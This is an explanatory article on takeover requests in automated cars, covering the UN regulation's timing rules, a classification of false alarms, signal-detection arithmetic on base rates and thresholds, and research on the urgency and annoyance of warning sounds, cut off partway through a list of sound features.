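# Urgency, annoyance and false alarms in driver takeover warnings

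## Takeover requests and the kinds of false alarm

A takeover request is a signal from an automated driving system for the driver to resume control of the car. It usually combines a change on the dashboard with a sound, a vibration or both. The system issues it when it reaches a limit, for example when the motorway exit is near, heavy rain has degraded the camera image or roadworks close the lane ahead. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the international rule for cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver's input, calls this a "transition demand".

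A takeover request has to get a driver's attention within seconds, even if the driver is reading an e-mail, and it has to keep doing so after a year of ownership. A loud, insistent warning gets attention quickly but may become less effective over time, because drivers can come to resent it, distrust it or switch the system off.

### Level 2, Level 3 and the time budget

How much a takeover request demands of a driver depends on what the driver was doing before it sounded. Carmakers and regulators grade automation on the 0-to-5 scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* explains that Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro can take a car through city streets from starting point to destination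 but still counts as Level 2, so the driver has to pay attention and take over whenever necessary. UN Regulation No. 171, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also leaves responsibility with the driver.

At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself in set conditions, so far mostly motorway traffic jams. The driver may look away, but must respond to a takeover request. BMW Group said drivers of its 7 Series must be ready to resume control "within a few seconds", for example at roadworks.

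Hardly any new car offers Level 3 in late 2026. In February, only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS had the option (heise, *Autonomous Driving*). By November, both makers had dropped Level 3 for the time being (Autohaus, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*). General Motors plans to introduce its own system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). BYD so far has only a test permit in China (TechNode, 2026, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*).

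BMW blamed weak demand and limited benefit to customers. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues list frequent takeover requests as another cause of the retreat. This is their interpretation, not a reason they cite from the makers, though a system that often returns control to the driver is plainly worth less to a buyer.

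Their own experiment also suggests that the levels are less distinct in practice than in the rules. They put eight Dutch driving assessors, senior staff who train driving examiners, into a Renault Espace that seemed to drive itself through real traffic jams while a hidden human drove it. The instructions let the assessors take their hands and feet off the controls and their eyes off the road until a takeover request came, but they generally kept watching the traffic. Professional habit may explain much of this, and eight professionals thinking aloud beside an experimenter on short drives don't represent tired commuters well. Still, when a request comes, a Level 3 driver could be absorbed in a film, already looking at the problem, or somewhere in between.

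The time budget is how long a driver has to act after a takeover request begins. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, but Level 3 would make no sense without a time budget. The United Nations regulation sets one indirectly. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins this manoeuvre.

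For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², which the regulation normally sets as the target maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another 35 metres. The request must therefore come about 200 metres, or 14 seconds, before the exit. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, these figures rise to about 520 metres and 19 seconds. Both calculations assume that the car holds its speed until it brakes. For an unforeseen event, such as a load that has fallen from a truck, the request must come as soon as the system detects it, and the distance available depends on how far ahead the sensors do so.

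Ten seconds is a workable but not generous amount of time for a takeover. In a test-track study by the German inspection company DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden, drivers given a clear request took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel (DEKRA, *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving*, 2024). That is only the start of a takeover, because the driver also has to work out what the traffic is doing.

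### How a takeover request differs from other warnings

Much of the evidence on false alarms in cars comes from collision warnings, which are given to people who are already driving. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) studied one such warning in a driving simulator. It was an abstract sound, 2.1 seconds long, that began two seconds before a hazard developed. A driver who hears such a sound already has hold of the wheel and can glance at the road to check the warning, then carry on if the road is clear.

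A takeover request is a signal for the driver to take over driving from the car. Its cause may be outside the car, such as missing lane markings or an approaching ambulance, or inside it, such as a failed sensor. Before judging the cause, the driver has to find the wheel and pedals and work out what the traffic is doing. A driver may respond to a collision warning by braking once and then carry on as before, whereas a driver who responds to a takeover request has to keep driving for the next few minutes or the rest of the trip.

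Reminders to watch the road or hold the wheel are about the driver's state. They belong mainly to Level 2, where the driver must pay attention, but Level 3 cars have a similar warning. Under the United Nations regulation, the system must keep checking that the driver could take over, using at least two signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it can't confirm this within 30 seconds, it must start a distinctive warning at once. The driver can end that warning by moving, and then go on reading. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the system must replace it with a takeover request. The driver can also trigger a request directly by unbuckling the seat belt, leaving the seat for more than a second or switching on the indicator.

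### The dilemma on one drive home

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone in a Level 3 car, in a motorway jam at 50 km/h, with roadworks ahead. The carmaker has chosen a gentle first signal, an orange light with a soft chime, to be followed if necessary by a red light and a harder sound. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a similar orange-then-red sequence for tunnels, with colours loosely modelled on the Mercedes and BMW displays. The radio is on, and the driver misses the chime. The UN rule requires the system to escalate the signal within four seconds, so the stronger one follows and the driver takes the wheel, having lost about four seconds of the time available to take over.

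The carmaker could save those seconds by opening with the harsh signal, but the driver would then also hear it every evening before the motorway exit. The exit is not urgent, and the driver has known about it since leaving the office. A driver who is startled each time will sooner or later blame the system.

When the harsh signal sounds on an open road, the driver grabs the wheel, sees no reason for the warning, and switches the automation back on. After this happens a few times, it becomes sensible to look up and search for a cause before putting the phone down. This habit usually does no harm, but it delays the takeover by two or three seconds when a sensor has failed and the view through the windscreen looks normal.

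Whether drivers learn to wait in this way has to be tested by experiment, and seems to depend on the kind of false alarm they have had.

### Lees and Lee's eight kinds of alarm

Researchers have often used signal detection theory to classify warnings only by whether the dangerous condition was present and whether the alarm sounded. An alarm without the condition is a false alarm. Lees and Lee objected that this leaves out the driver's view. In their simulator, random false alarms lowered drivers' trust and willingness to respond, whereas useless alarms with an understandable cause fostered both.

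Their alternative uses three things people weigh when deciding whether to trust a machine: its purpose, its process (how it works) and its performance. Each becomes a yes-or-no question about an alarm. Did the designer intend an alarm in this situation? Can the driver see what sets it off, and so predict it? Was it useful? The possible combinations of answers give eight types of alarm.

| Type | Intended? | Predictable? | Useful? | Consequence that Lees and Lee expected |
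|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps drivers notice hazards and respond; promotes trust |
| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | No | Helps drivers understand the system; annoys them if frequent |
| Incomprehensible | Yes | No | Yes | Drivers may ignore it, depending on their trust |
| Unappreciated | Yes | No | No | Lowers trust and compliance |
| Fortuitous | No | Yes | Yes | Helps, but may lead drivers to use the system in ways the designer did not intend |
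| Inadvertent or nuisance | No | Yes | No | Helps drivers understand the system; may damage its credibility |
| Unforeseen | No | No | Yes | As for fortuitous alarms |
| False | No | No | No | Carries no information about hazards; may undermine trust |

Lees and Lee tested only the accurate, unnecessary and false types, so the consequences in the other rows are reasoned expectations. Their scheme was meant for collision warnings, but it also fits takeover requests fairly well, and most of the examples can come from roadworks.

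An accurate request sounds when cones narrow the motorway ahead and the system cannot follow the temporary lane. The driver looks up, sees the cones and steers past them.

A request is unnecessary if, for example, the crew has finished and reopened the lane but left its signs on the verge. The system detects the signs and issues a request, as the designer intended. The driver also sees the signs, understands what happened, and takes over a car that could have driven on. A request issued when the driver unbuckles the seat belt to take off a jacket is also of this type, because the designer intended it and its cause is obvious, but the driver didn't need it.

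A nuisance request, in Lees and Lee's sense, is one that no designer wanted but that the driver can learn to expect. Their examples for collision warnings are vehicles in the next lane, roadside objects and clutter on curves. A takeover system might issue a nuisance request when its camera wrongly detects a seam of fresh tar under a bridge as a lane marking running off to the side. If the request sounded there every evening, the driver would learn within a week to expect it at that bridge.

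A false request has no cause that the driver could find or learn. Sensor noise triggers it on a dry, straight, empty road, and the next day it may happen somewhere else or not at all.

Lees and Lee's "nuisance" type is much narrower than the everyday word. In ordinary speech, a nuisance alarm is any warning the driver experiences as useless, which includes both the request for the cleared roadworks and the request on the empty road. This broader sense suits questions about annoyance, but it doesn't separate interruptions the driver can make sense of from those the driver can't, which is the difference they cared about.

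The example of the cleared roadworks also shows that one type may differ only slightly from another. If the crew has taken its signs away and only the car's digital map still lists the works, the error in the data is the same as before, but the driver now sees an ordinary road. If the designer meant the car to act on the map, the request is "unappreciated" in Lees and Lee's terms, but to the driver it looks just like a false alarm.

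This is likely to happen more often with takeover requests than with collision warnings, because drivers often cannot see what triggers the requests. A well-founded request after a sensor failure falls into the "incomprehensible" row unless something explains it. In the test-track study that DEKRA described, the road looked the same to all participants, but some received a request with no apparent cause and others received one with the words "sensor malfunction" on the cockpit display. A need to understand the cause was also one of five themes that Bazilinskyy and colleagues drew from the recorded thoughts of the driving assessors in the Dutch experiment.

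Drivers also find it harder to judge whether a takeover request was useful. After an unneeded collision warning, the driver sees the car in front pull away and knows the alarm was pointless. A driver who obeys a takeover request seldom finds out whether the automation would have coped. Drivers will therefore mistake some unneeded requests for necessary ones, and some necessary requests will give the system a reputation for false alarms.

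### What happens when the driver ignores a groundless request

A driver who ignores a false collision warning loses nothing, and even avoids a pointless stab at the brakes. With a takeover request the machinery keeps running whether or not the request had a good reason. The United Nations regulation lays down the sequence:

- At the start, the driver gets a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Films, games and other non-driving activities on the car's own screens stop. The car goes on driving itself.
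- After four seconds at the latest, the signal escalates and, if the car is moving, includes a vibration or other touch signal. It stays escalated until the request ends.
- After ten seconds at the earliest, the car begins the minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill.
- Once the car is standing, the system switches itself off, and the car does not move again until the driver moves it.

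A request ends only when the driver deactivates the system or the minimum risk manoeuvre begins. The regulation makes no exception for a request that turns out to be groundless, so the request continues even if the roadworks prove to be gone after five seconds.

A system that can change lanes during the manoeuvre should head for the safest stopping place within reach, such as a hard shoulder. One that cannot is therefore limited to 60 km/h and stops in its own lane. A driver who ignores a groundless request in such a car may end up stationary in moving traffic with the hazard lights flashing. A less serious consequence is that after any minimum risk manoeuvre the system stays unavailable until the driver next starts the car. The wording seems to include cases where the driver steps in halfway through the braking. If so, a driver who takes over after twelve seconds instead of nine can lose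 the automation for the rest of the trip.

The regulation rules out the worst outcome, in which the car stops steering when the driver doesn't respond. The system has to keep operating during an ordinary request. After a severe failure, however, it may begin the stopping manoeuvre immediately, and it may no longer meet all the requirements.

A driver who has heard many false collision warnings can benefit from ignoring the next one. Under these rules, however, refusing a takeover request outright is a bad policy even for a driver who is certain that it is groundless, although delaying has almost no consequences until the tenth second. If drivers respond to these incentives, groundless requests should lead to slow, grudging takeovers and reluctance to use the system more than to requests with no response. This prediction is based on the text of the regulation and assumes that drivers know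 roughly what their car will do, which many may not. It also holds only where this regulation or a similar one applies. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which also covers the signals between car and driver, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

### Compliance, reliance and misses

Faulty warnings can affect both compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on a warning when it sounds, while reliance means trusting that all is well when no warning sounds. Lees and Lee, who take the pair from a 2004 paper by Meyer, describe compliance as a willingness to respond to warnings and reliance as a willingness to depend on them to indicate threats. A driver who searches the road for a reason before taking the wheel has started to comply less, while one who keeps glancing up from the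 phone although nothing has sounded shows low reliance.

Level 3 depends on both. A Level 3 driver who reads while the car is moving relies completely on the system, and the rules permit this. A Level 2 driver who reads relies on the system just as much but breaches the duty to watch the road.

The opposite error to a false alarm is a miss, in which a situation needs a warning and gets none. DEKRA reported a test drive that staged a miss near the end. While the 49 participants were busy with e-mail, a book or another task of their choice, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without any signal. None of them took control both safely and in time. When drivers have stopped watching the road, a single miss can do more harm than many false alarms, so designers have good reason to set the trigger to warn too often rather than too rarely.

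## Why most warnings of rare events are false

Designers who would rather warn too often than too rarely still have to ask how many of their warnings will be false. That depends as much on how rare the danger is as on how good the sensors are. If one situation in a thousand calls for a takeover, a system that judges 99% of situations correctly will give about ten false alarms for every true warning.

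Signal detection theory explains why most warnings of rare events are false. According to Hansman's lecture *Information & Signal Detection Theory* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the theory began as a way to set radar thresholds and later became the basis of alerting theory.

### Noisy evidence and a threshold

Suppose a Level 3 car uses its cameras to judge whether it can keep following the lane. The software reduces the images to a single number, x, which rises as the lane markings get harder to detect. On an ordinary road x is usually low, but glare, rain and seams of tar can raise it. Where the markings run out, x is usually high, though a clean kerb may lower it. Some values of x occur in both situations, so any rule based on x will sometimes be wrong.

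The simplest rule is to issue a takeover request when x exceeds a threshold, k, and otherwise stay silent. If the situation called for a takeover, a request is a hit and silence is a miss. If it did not, a request is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Unnecessary alarms count as false alarms in this scheme and the calculations based on it.

The hit rate, H, is the share of situations that require a takeover in which the system issues a request. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless situations in which it issues one.

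Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", expresses how well x separates the two kinds of situation. It is the distance between the average x in harmless situations and the average x in situations that call for a takeover, in units of the standard deviation. The usual simplification is that x follows a bell curve of the same width in both. If the harmless curve has its centre at zero, then

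F = 1 − Φ(k)

H = 1 − Φ(k − d′)

where Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k. Raising k, which researchers call the criterion, lowers F and H together, and lowering k raises both. To get fewer false alarms without more misses, the designer needs a larger d′, and that takes better sensors or better software.

### From the hit rate to the share of true warnings

H and F are useful to an engineer who already knows which situations were dangerous. A driver knows only that the warning has sounded, and needs to know how likely it is to be true. That probability is the positive predictive value, PPV, and Bayes' rule gives it as

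PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is the base rate, the share of all situations that call for a takeover. The top line counts the true warnings and the bottom line counts all warnings.

If 10 of every 10,000 situations call for a takeover, p is 0.001. A system with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% catches 9.9 of those 10 on average. It also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other 9,990 situations, or 99.9 on average. Only 9% of the roughly 110 warnings are true.

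These rates imply a d′ of 4.65, which is very good. With the same d′, the designer can raise the threshold until the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, but the hit rate then drops to 94%. The driver hears about 19 warnings instead of 110. About 48% of those 19 are true, but expected misses rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

Hansman writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds, which simplifies the arithmetic. Before the warning, the odds that the situation calls for a takeover are 1 to 999. The warning multiplies these odds by H/F, the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate. At the lower threshold H/F is 99, so the odds become roughly 1 to 10. For most warnings to be true, H/F must exceed the odds against the event. In practice, the false alarm rate must be lower than the base rate.

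A second sensor with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 99 again. If the system warned only when both sensors agreed, about 91% of its warnings would be true. That holds only if the sensors err independently, and bad weather can affect both. *Evidence of Absence* (Xu and Sankar, 2026), a study of using microphones to detect hidden vehicles, gives the example of heavy rain that soils a camera lens and also raises the background noise.

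Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the base-rate argument for cars when reliable, low-cost radars were becoming available. They accepted that developers had built sensitive systems with high detection rates and low false alarm rates, but argued that the probability of a collision given an alarm can still be quite low because collisions are so rare. Their argument was analytical and concerned collision warnings, but the same arithmetic applies to a request to take over because of a fallen load or a failed sensor.

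Lees and Lee designed their simulator experiment with this in mind. Drivers met three harmless events for every critical one of the same kind. In the groups with imperfect warnings, 5 of the 17 alarms were accurate, a PPV of 29%, which is higher than the 9% in the example.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Whether 9% or 48% is the better result depends on what the errors cost. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The system should warn whenever silence has the higher expected cost. This is the case when the observed x is more than β times as likely in a situation that calls for a takeover as in a harmless one, where

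β = [(1 − p)/p] × (C_FA/C_M)

With the two equal bell curves, the optimal threshold is

k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. A rarer danger therefore calls for a stricter threshold, and a costlier miss for a more lenient one. The table applies this to the 10,000 situations, with d′ at 4.65 throughout.

| | Lenient | Stricter | Very strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold k | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.81 |
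| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| Hit rate | 99% | 94% | 80% |
| False alarms | 99.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Misses | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 9% | 48% | 92% |
| Optimal if one miss costs as much as | 999 false alarms | 29 false alarms | 1 false alarm |

Almost nobody would choose the last column for a Level 3 car, because there a missed hazard counts as no worse than a needless interruption. The first column is easier to defend, because a miss like the one DEKRA staged can cause a crash, while a false alarm wastes a few seconds and causes some irritation. If one miss is as bad as a thousand false alarms, a system whose warnings are 91% false has the right threshold.

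Even with an optimal threshold, the share of true warnings falls as danger becomes rarer. If only one situation in 10,000 called for a takeover, and misses and false alarms were as harmful as before, the best threshold would rise from 2.33 to 2.82, but the share of true warnings would still fall from 9% to 4%. Better automation could have this effect, because a car that handles more situations by itself has fewer real reasons to warn the driver. Unless it also gets better at detecting the situations it can't handle, a larger share of its warnings will be false.

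The formula's weakness is that it treats C_FA as fixed. If false alarms make drivers slower to obey the next true warning, each one does harm beyond the irritation it causes, and the optimum moves towards the stricter settings. C_FA can also vary from moment to moment. Hansman cites the engine fire alert in an airliner, which the aircraft suppresses during take-off because a false alarm is especially harmful then.

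### Earlier warnings are less accurate

A warning also has to leave the driver enough time. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an MIT thesis on collision warnings, works through the case of a stationary object on a highway. If the car travels at speed v, the driver responds after t_r seconds and the car then brakes at a constant rate a, the warning must come at least

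t = t_r + v/(2a)

seconds before the car would reach the object at its present speed. Jones assumes 60 mph (97 km/h) and hard braking at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, which makes the braking term 1.7 seconds. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs the warning 3.2 seconds ahead, when the object is 86 metres away. For distracted or sceptical drivers, Jones considers response times of three and six seconds. The formula then gives 4.7 and 7.7 seconds, or 126 and 207 metres.

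Takeover requests need even more distance. The United Nations regulation normally guarantees the driver ten seconds, in which a car at 60 mph covers 268 metres.

The evidence gets worse over such distances. Jones points out that sensors locate distant objects less accurately, so something at the roadside can appear to be in the lane. On a bend, the car may point for a fraction of a second at an object it will pass safely as it continues to turn. Other vehicles may also change course before the car reaches them, and even a perfect sensor cannot measure what their drivers are about to do.

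Jones and Hansman both describe this trade-off with the system operating characteristic, a curve that Hansman credits to the engineer James Kuchar. Each point on the curve represents a possible moment of warning and combines two probabilities. The first is the probability that the driver would have avoided the hazard without the warning, which makes the warning unnecessary. The second is the probability that the driver avoids the hazard with the warning, which makes it successful. A very early warning is nearly always successful but usually unnecessary, while a very late one is seldom unnecessary but often fails. Unlike the simple threshold model, the curve accounts for the driver's response time and braking, so it can show that the same sensor gives a good warning to an alert driver and a useless one to a slow driver.

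Xu and Sankar measured how quickly accuracy declines as the prediction is made earlier. They used recordings from a car with 56 microphones at blind junctions, where a building hid any approaching vehicle, to test whether software could hear the vehicle before it came into view. They measured accuracy as the probability that a moment with a hidden vehicle scores higher than a moment without one, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 92% in the last second before the vehicle appeared, 87% in the last two seconds and 70% over the whole hidden approach. If the scores with and without a hidden vehicle follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 2.0, 1.6 and 0.7. A system that predicts its own limits faces the same difficulty, although this study tested warnings of hidden vehicles rather than takeover warnings.

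The two trade-offs can also make each other worse. Jones notes that drivers respond more slowly when unnecessary alerts have made them sceptical. They therefore need earlier warnings, which are more often unnecessary.

### What error rates amount to on the road

The best real-world figure among these sources comes from a US government field test of a collision warning system, which Lees and Lee cite. Over 49,000 miles with the system on, 66 drivers received about one warning per 100 miles, and the false alarm rate was 0.45 per 100 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would get about one false alarm a week.

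If the warning count includes the false alarms, 45% of the warnings were false, compared with 91% in the worked example. The other 55% cannot all have been necessary, because that would mean 66 people came close to a crash about 270 times in 49,000 miles. Many of those warnings probably had a real cause, such as a car ahead slowing to turn off, but didn't require the driver to do anything they weren't already doing.

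Researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. In the field test it is the number of false alarms per 100 miles, and in signal detection theory it is the share of harmless situations that trigger an alarm. The 71% failure rate in Lees and Lee's simulator is a share of alarms. They compare it with computer simulations of four warning algorithms, in which the false alarm rate ranged from 14.5% to 74.6%. Those simulations estimated the probability of a false alarm in particular pre-crash scenarios, so the percentages may not be comparable. However, Lees and Lee say that their drivers heard false and unnecessary alarms far more often than drivers in the field test.

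Rates per situation are especially hard to interpret for a moving car, because driving does not divide naturally into situations. The software keeps reassessing the road. If it made one independent decision a second, a 1% false alarm rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour. To match the field test at 50 mph, it could give only one false alarm in 16,000 decisions. Real decisions are not independent, since one second of road looks much like the next. Errors therefore tend to merge into fewer, longer alarms, though the number of false alarms can still be very high.

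Xu and Sankar show that a low error rate per time window can still produce many false alarms per hour. When they set the threshold so that the software would wrongly detect a hidden vehicle in no more than 1%, 2% or 5% of time windows, it produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour, respectively. At the 2% setting, it caught 88% of the hidden vehicles, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view. The hourly figures are rough because the recordings without a vehicle total only about six minutes. The rate of 107 per hour is based on 11 alarms and has a 95% interval of 19 to 214.

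The base-rate problem is also hard to see in this test because 42 of the 83 recordings contained an approaching vehicle. At the 2% setting, about three-quarters of the alarms were therefore true. If a car met one hidden vehicle per hour and false alarms continued at the measured rate, fewer than 1% of alarms would be true. That share would be higher if the system listened only at blind junctions. However, these recordings came from a stationary car. When the car was moving, the 2% setting caught only 29% of the hidden vehicles.

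In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the rate of false alarms and measured how many takeovers the models caught. Their data came from 150 volunteers who drove their own cars with Level 2 assistance. The models had to predict whether the driver would take back control within the next three seconds. At one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers. Its inputs included the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, so it was often detecting a takeover that had already begun. When the researchers withheld those signals and required the prediction at least one second before the driver acted, the models caught at most 2%.

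This result comes from low sensitivity, not a low base rate. The remaining signals revealed very little about what the driver was going to do. The recordings contain 1,793 takeovers in about 89 hours of assisted driving, or 20 an hour, so even a model that catches 28% of them makes several correct predictions for each false one. "False alarm" also has a different meaning here. The drivers started 92.5% of the takeovers themselves, so a false alarm was a predicted takeover that the driver did not make, whether or not it would have been wise. A takeover request depends on what the automation can handle, and a car may have better information about that than about the driver's intentions.

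*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers a narrower version of the task, predicting whether Level 2 assistance will disengage within three seconds when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. The model caught 33% of the disengagements when it raised a false alarm in 2.3% of the episodes without one. It caught 48% at a false alarm rate of 5.3%, and 58% at 11.6%. The d′ is between 1.4 and 1.6 in all three cases, about what one would expect if only the alarm threshold changed.

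Wang and Zhou warn that these are not false alarm rates per hour of driving, which would require continuous recordings. In the worked example, where only 10 of 10,000 situations call for a takeover, the middle setting would give about 5 true warnings and 530 false ones.

### Planned takeovers are the exception

The argument depends on p being small, and for some takeover requests it is close to 1. A car that can drive itself only on motorways must hand over whenever its route leaves one. Suppose drivers follow the planned route at 95% of these exits. A system that issued a request before every such exit, without using sensors to judge the need, would be right 95% of the time. The other 5% of requests would go to drivers who had decided to stay on the motorway, and they would understand at once why the request was issued.

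Published counts of planned and unplanned takeover requests would test this directly, but the closest available figures are for Level 2 systems. Of all 16,446 takeovers in Wang and Zhou's collection, 60% accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light or sign. These labels are somewhat uncertain, because a second check of 325 clips matched the original labels only 79% of the time. The share would also be different for a Level 3 car on a motorway, where there are no traffic lights. Still, a car with a planned route could predict many of the turns and some of the lane changes without detecting anything unusual.

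Planning helps only while the plan is up to date. If a digital map lists ten sets of roadworks but crews have already cleared three, three in ten resulting requests will be unnecessary, even if the car's cameras are excellent. For these requests, more frequent map updates would help more than a stricter threshold.

An average over all requests can therefore be misleading. A commuter who leaves the motorway twice a day on 220 working days gets 440 requests a year at exits, and these are almost always justified. If the car also issues one true and ten false requests on the open road, about 98% of the year's requests are true, even though 10 of the 11 on the open road are false.

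## Which features of a sound convey urgency and which annoy

A carmaker could give that commuter two sounds, a mild one for the 440 requests at motorway exits and a harsh one for the eleven on the open road. This would follow the rule of urgency mapping, which is that a warning should seem as urgent as the situation is. In *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*, Hellier and Edworthy (1999) treated the rule as well established.

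A designer of warnings has to know which features make a sound seem urgent and whether the same features make it annoying. If urgency and annoyance always rose together, a sound that drew more attention would also annoy the driver more. Most experiments on this question tested collision warnings, or sounds without any context, rather than takeover requests.

### The parts of a warning sound

Bazilinskyy, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Take-over requests in highly automated driving*, surveyed people about takeover requests and played them beeps that illustrate the terms used to describe warning sounds. Each beep, or pulse, was a single tone lasting 240 milliseconds. Two pulses separated by a 100-millisecond silence, the interpulse interval, formed a burst. The burst repeated after a longer silence, which lasted 2 seconds in the slowest version and 0.43 seconds in the fastest.

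The duty cycle, the share of time that sound is playing, was 83% within each burst. Over the whole alert, it was 19% in the slowest version and 48% in the fastest.

A pulse can start at full loudness or swell over some tens of milliseconds, which is called its onset. Its offset, the way it ends, can also be abrupt or gradual. Pitch depends mainly on the fundamental frequency, which was 1840 Hz for these beeps. Harmonics, tones at multiples of that frequency, make a sound harsher.

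Designers can rarely change one feature of a sound without changing others. For example, the fastest version of the beeps also had more bursts than the slowest (11 versus 4) and a higher duty cycle.

### From rankings to a power law

Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, measured urgency in two ways. In the first, twelve psychology students compared seven sounds without any driving context. In each trial they heard three of the sounds and picked the most urgent, then the next most urgent. Seven trials were enough to compare every pair of sounds once. A student who ranks A above B, B above C and C above A is inconsistent, and fewer such cases mean a firmer ranking. The students scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on a consistency index with a maximum of 1.

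Comparisons yield an order but not distances. The students therefore also gave each sound a number from 0 to 100, where 100 stood for the most urgent sound they could imagine. If one sound seemed twice as urgent as another, it had to get twice the number. To these ratings the researchers fitted Stevens's power law, a formula from 1957 that relates the physical size of a stimulus to its perceived strength:

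S = k × O^m

S is the perceived urgency, O is the physical feature and k is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent m expresses how strongly urgency responds to the feature. For the speed of the pulses, the fit was

S = 18.32 × (2500/t)^0.61

where t is the time in milliseconds from the start of one pulse to the start of the next. The pulses lasted 200 milliseconds. With a gap of 9 milliseconds between them, t is 209 and the predicted urgency is 83. With a gap of 950 milliseconds it is 29. Doubling the speed raises urgency by 53%, because 2^0.61 is 1.53.

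The fitted lines accounted for at least 99% of the variation among seven averages, each taken over twelve people, so we can learn little from the fit about how much individual listeners differ.

Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993), in *Improving auditory warning design*, applied the law to the design of warnings. They scaled four features: speed, fundamental frequency, number of repetitions and inharmonicity, which is how far the overtones depart from exact multiples of the fundamental. They used the exponents to calculate how much three of these features must change to produce equal steps in urgency. With the exponents this group later reported, 1.35 for speed and 0.37 for pitch, a designer who wants a warning to seem 50% more urgent can speed up the pulses by 35% or triple the pitch. The researchers combined such steps in new sounds and predicted how listeners would rank their urgency.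 The listeners' rankings correlated highly with the predictions, though some features still affected urgency more than others after the steps had been equalised.

Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991) found that rhythm, pitch range, melody and the shape of the pulse also had consistent effects.

### How far to trust the exponents

The table gives the exponents from this line of work, together with the one that Bazilinskyy and colleagues obtained for their takeover beeps.

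| Feature | Study | Exponent | Rise in urgency when the feature doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions | Hellier and Edworthy, 1989 | 0.69 | 61% |
| Speed | Hellier and Edworthy, 1989 | 0.61 | 53% |
| Length | Hellier and Edworthy, 1989 | 0.49 | 40% |
| Speed | Hellier and colleagues, 1993 | 1.35 | 155% |
| Pitch | Hellier and Edworthy, 1999 | 0.37 | 29% |
| Speed of takeover beeps | Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2018 | 0.66 | 58% |

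The three figures for speed show an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. Gonzalez, Lewis and Baldwin (2012), in *Revisiting pulse rate, frequency and perceived urgency*, repeated the measurements in four experiments set in a driving context and got exponents between 0.47 and 0.77. They suggested that the link between pulse rate and urgency may have weakened since the early 1990s, but the 1989 exponent of 0.61 lies inside their range, so differences in method could explain the drop just as well as a change in listeners.

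The rating scale alone can change the exponent substantially. In the takeover survey, people rated how far they agreed that a sound was urgent on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.28 for the slowest beeps to 4.20 for the fastest, while the number of beeps per second rose about 2.6-fold. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, the exponent would have been near 1 instead of 0.66. Bazilinskyy and colleagues caution that their respondents did not rate urgency on a true ratio scale. A designer can rely on faster beeps seeming more urgent, but not on urgency rising by a particular percentage.

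Faster pulses sound more urgent only up to a point. Russo and Jones (2007), in *Urgency is a non-monotonic function of pulse rate*, played 30 young listeners pulses of white noise at rates from 3 to 200 per second. Urgency rose up to about 18 pulses per second, fell as the pulses blurred together, and rose again once they fused into a tone with a recognisable pitch. The exponent relating urgency to pulse rate was 1.10 in the slow range and 0.32 where people heard a pitch, close to the values of 1.35 for speed and 0.37 for pitch. The takeover beeps in the survey came at about 0.8 to 2 per second, well below the first peak.

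### Features that raise urgency more than annoyance

The power law describes urgency but not annoyance. Tan and Lerner (1995) studied sounds for crash warnings in cars and found a correlation of .78 between ratings of urgency and annoyance, which means the two ratings share 61% of their variation. This suggests that urgent sounds are usually annoying.

A correlation across many sounds cannot show which feature is responsible. Some features might raise both ratings equally while others raise mainly one. Marshall, Lee and Austria (2007), in *Alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, tested this by changing features separately. They ran three experiments with 72 participants in total. Each experiment varied three features at two levels, which makes eight combinations. The nine features were:

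- the formants, which resemble a series of harmonics
- the length of the pulse
- the interpulse interval
- the onset
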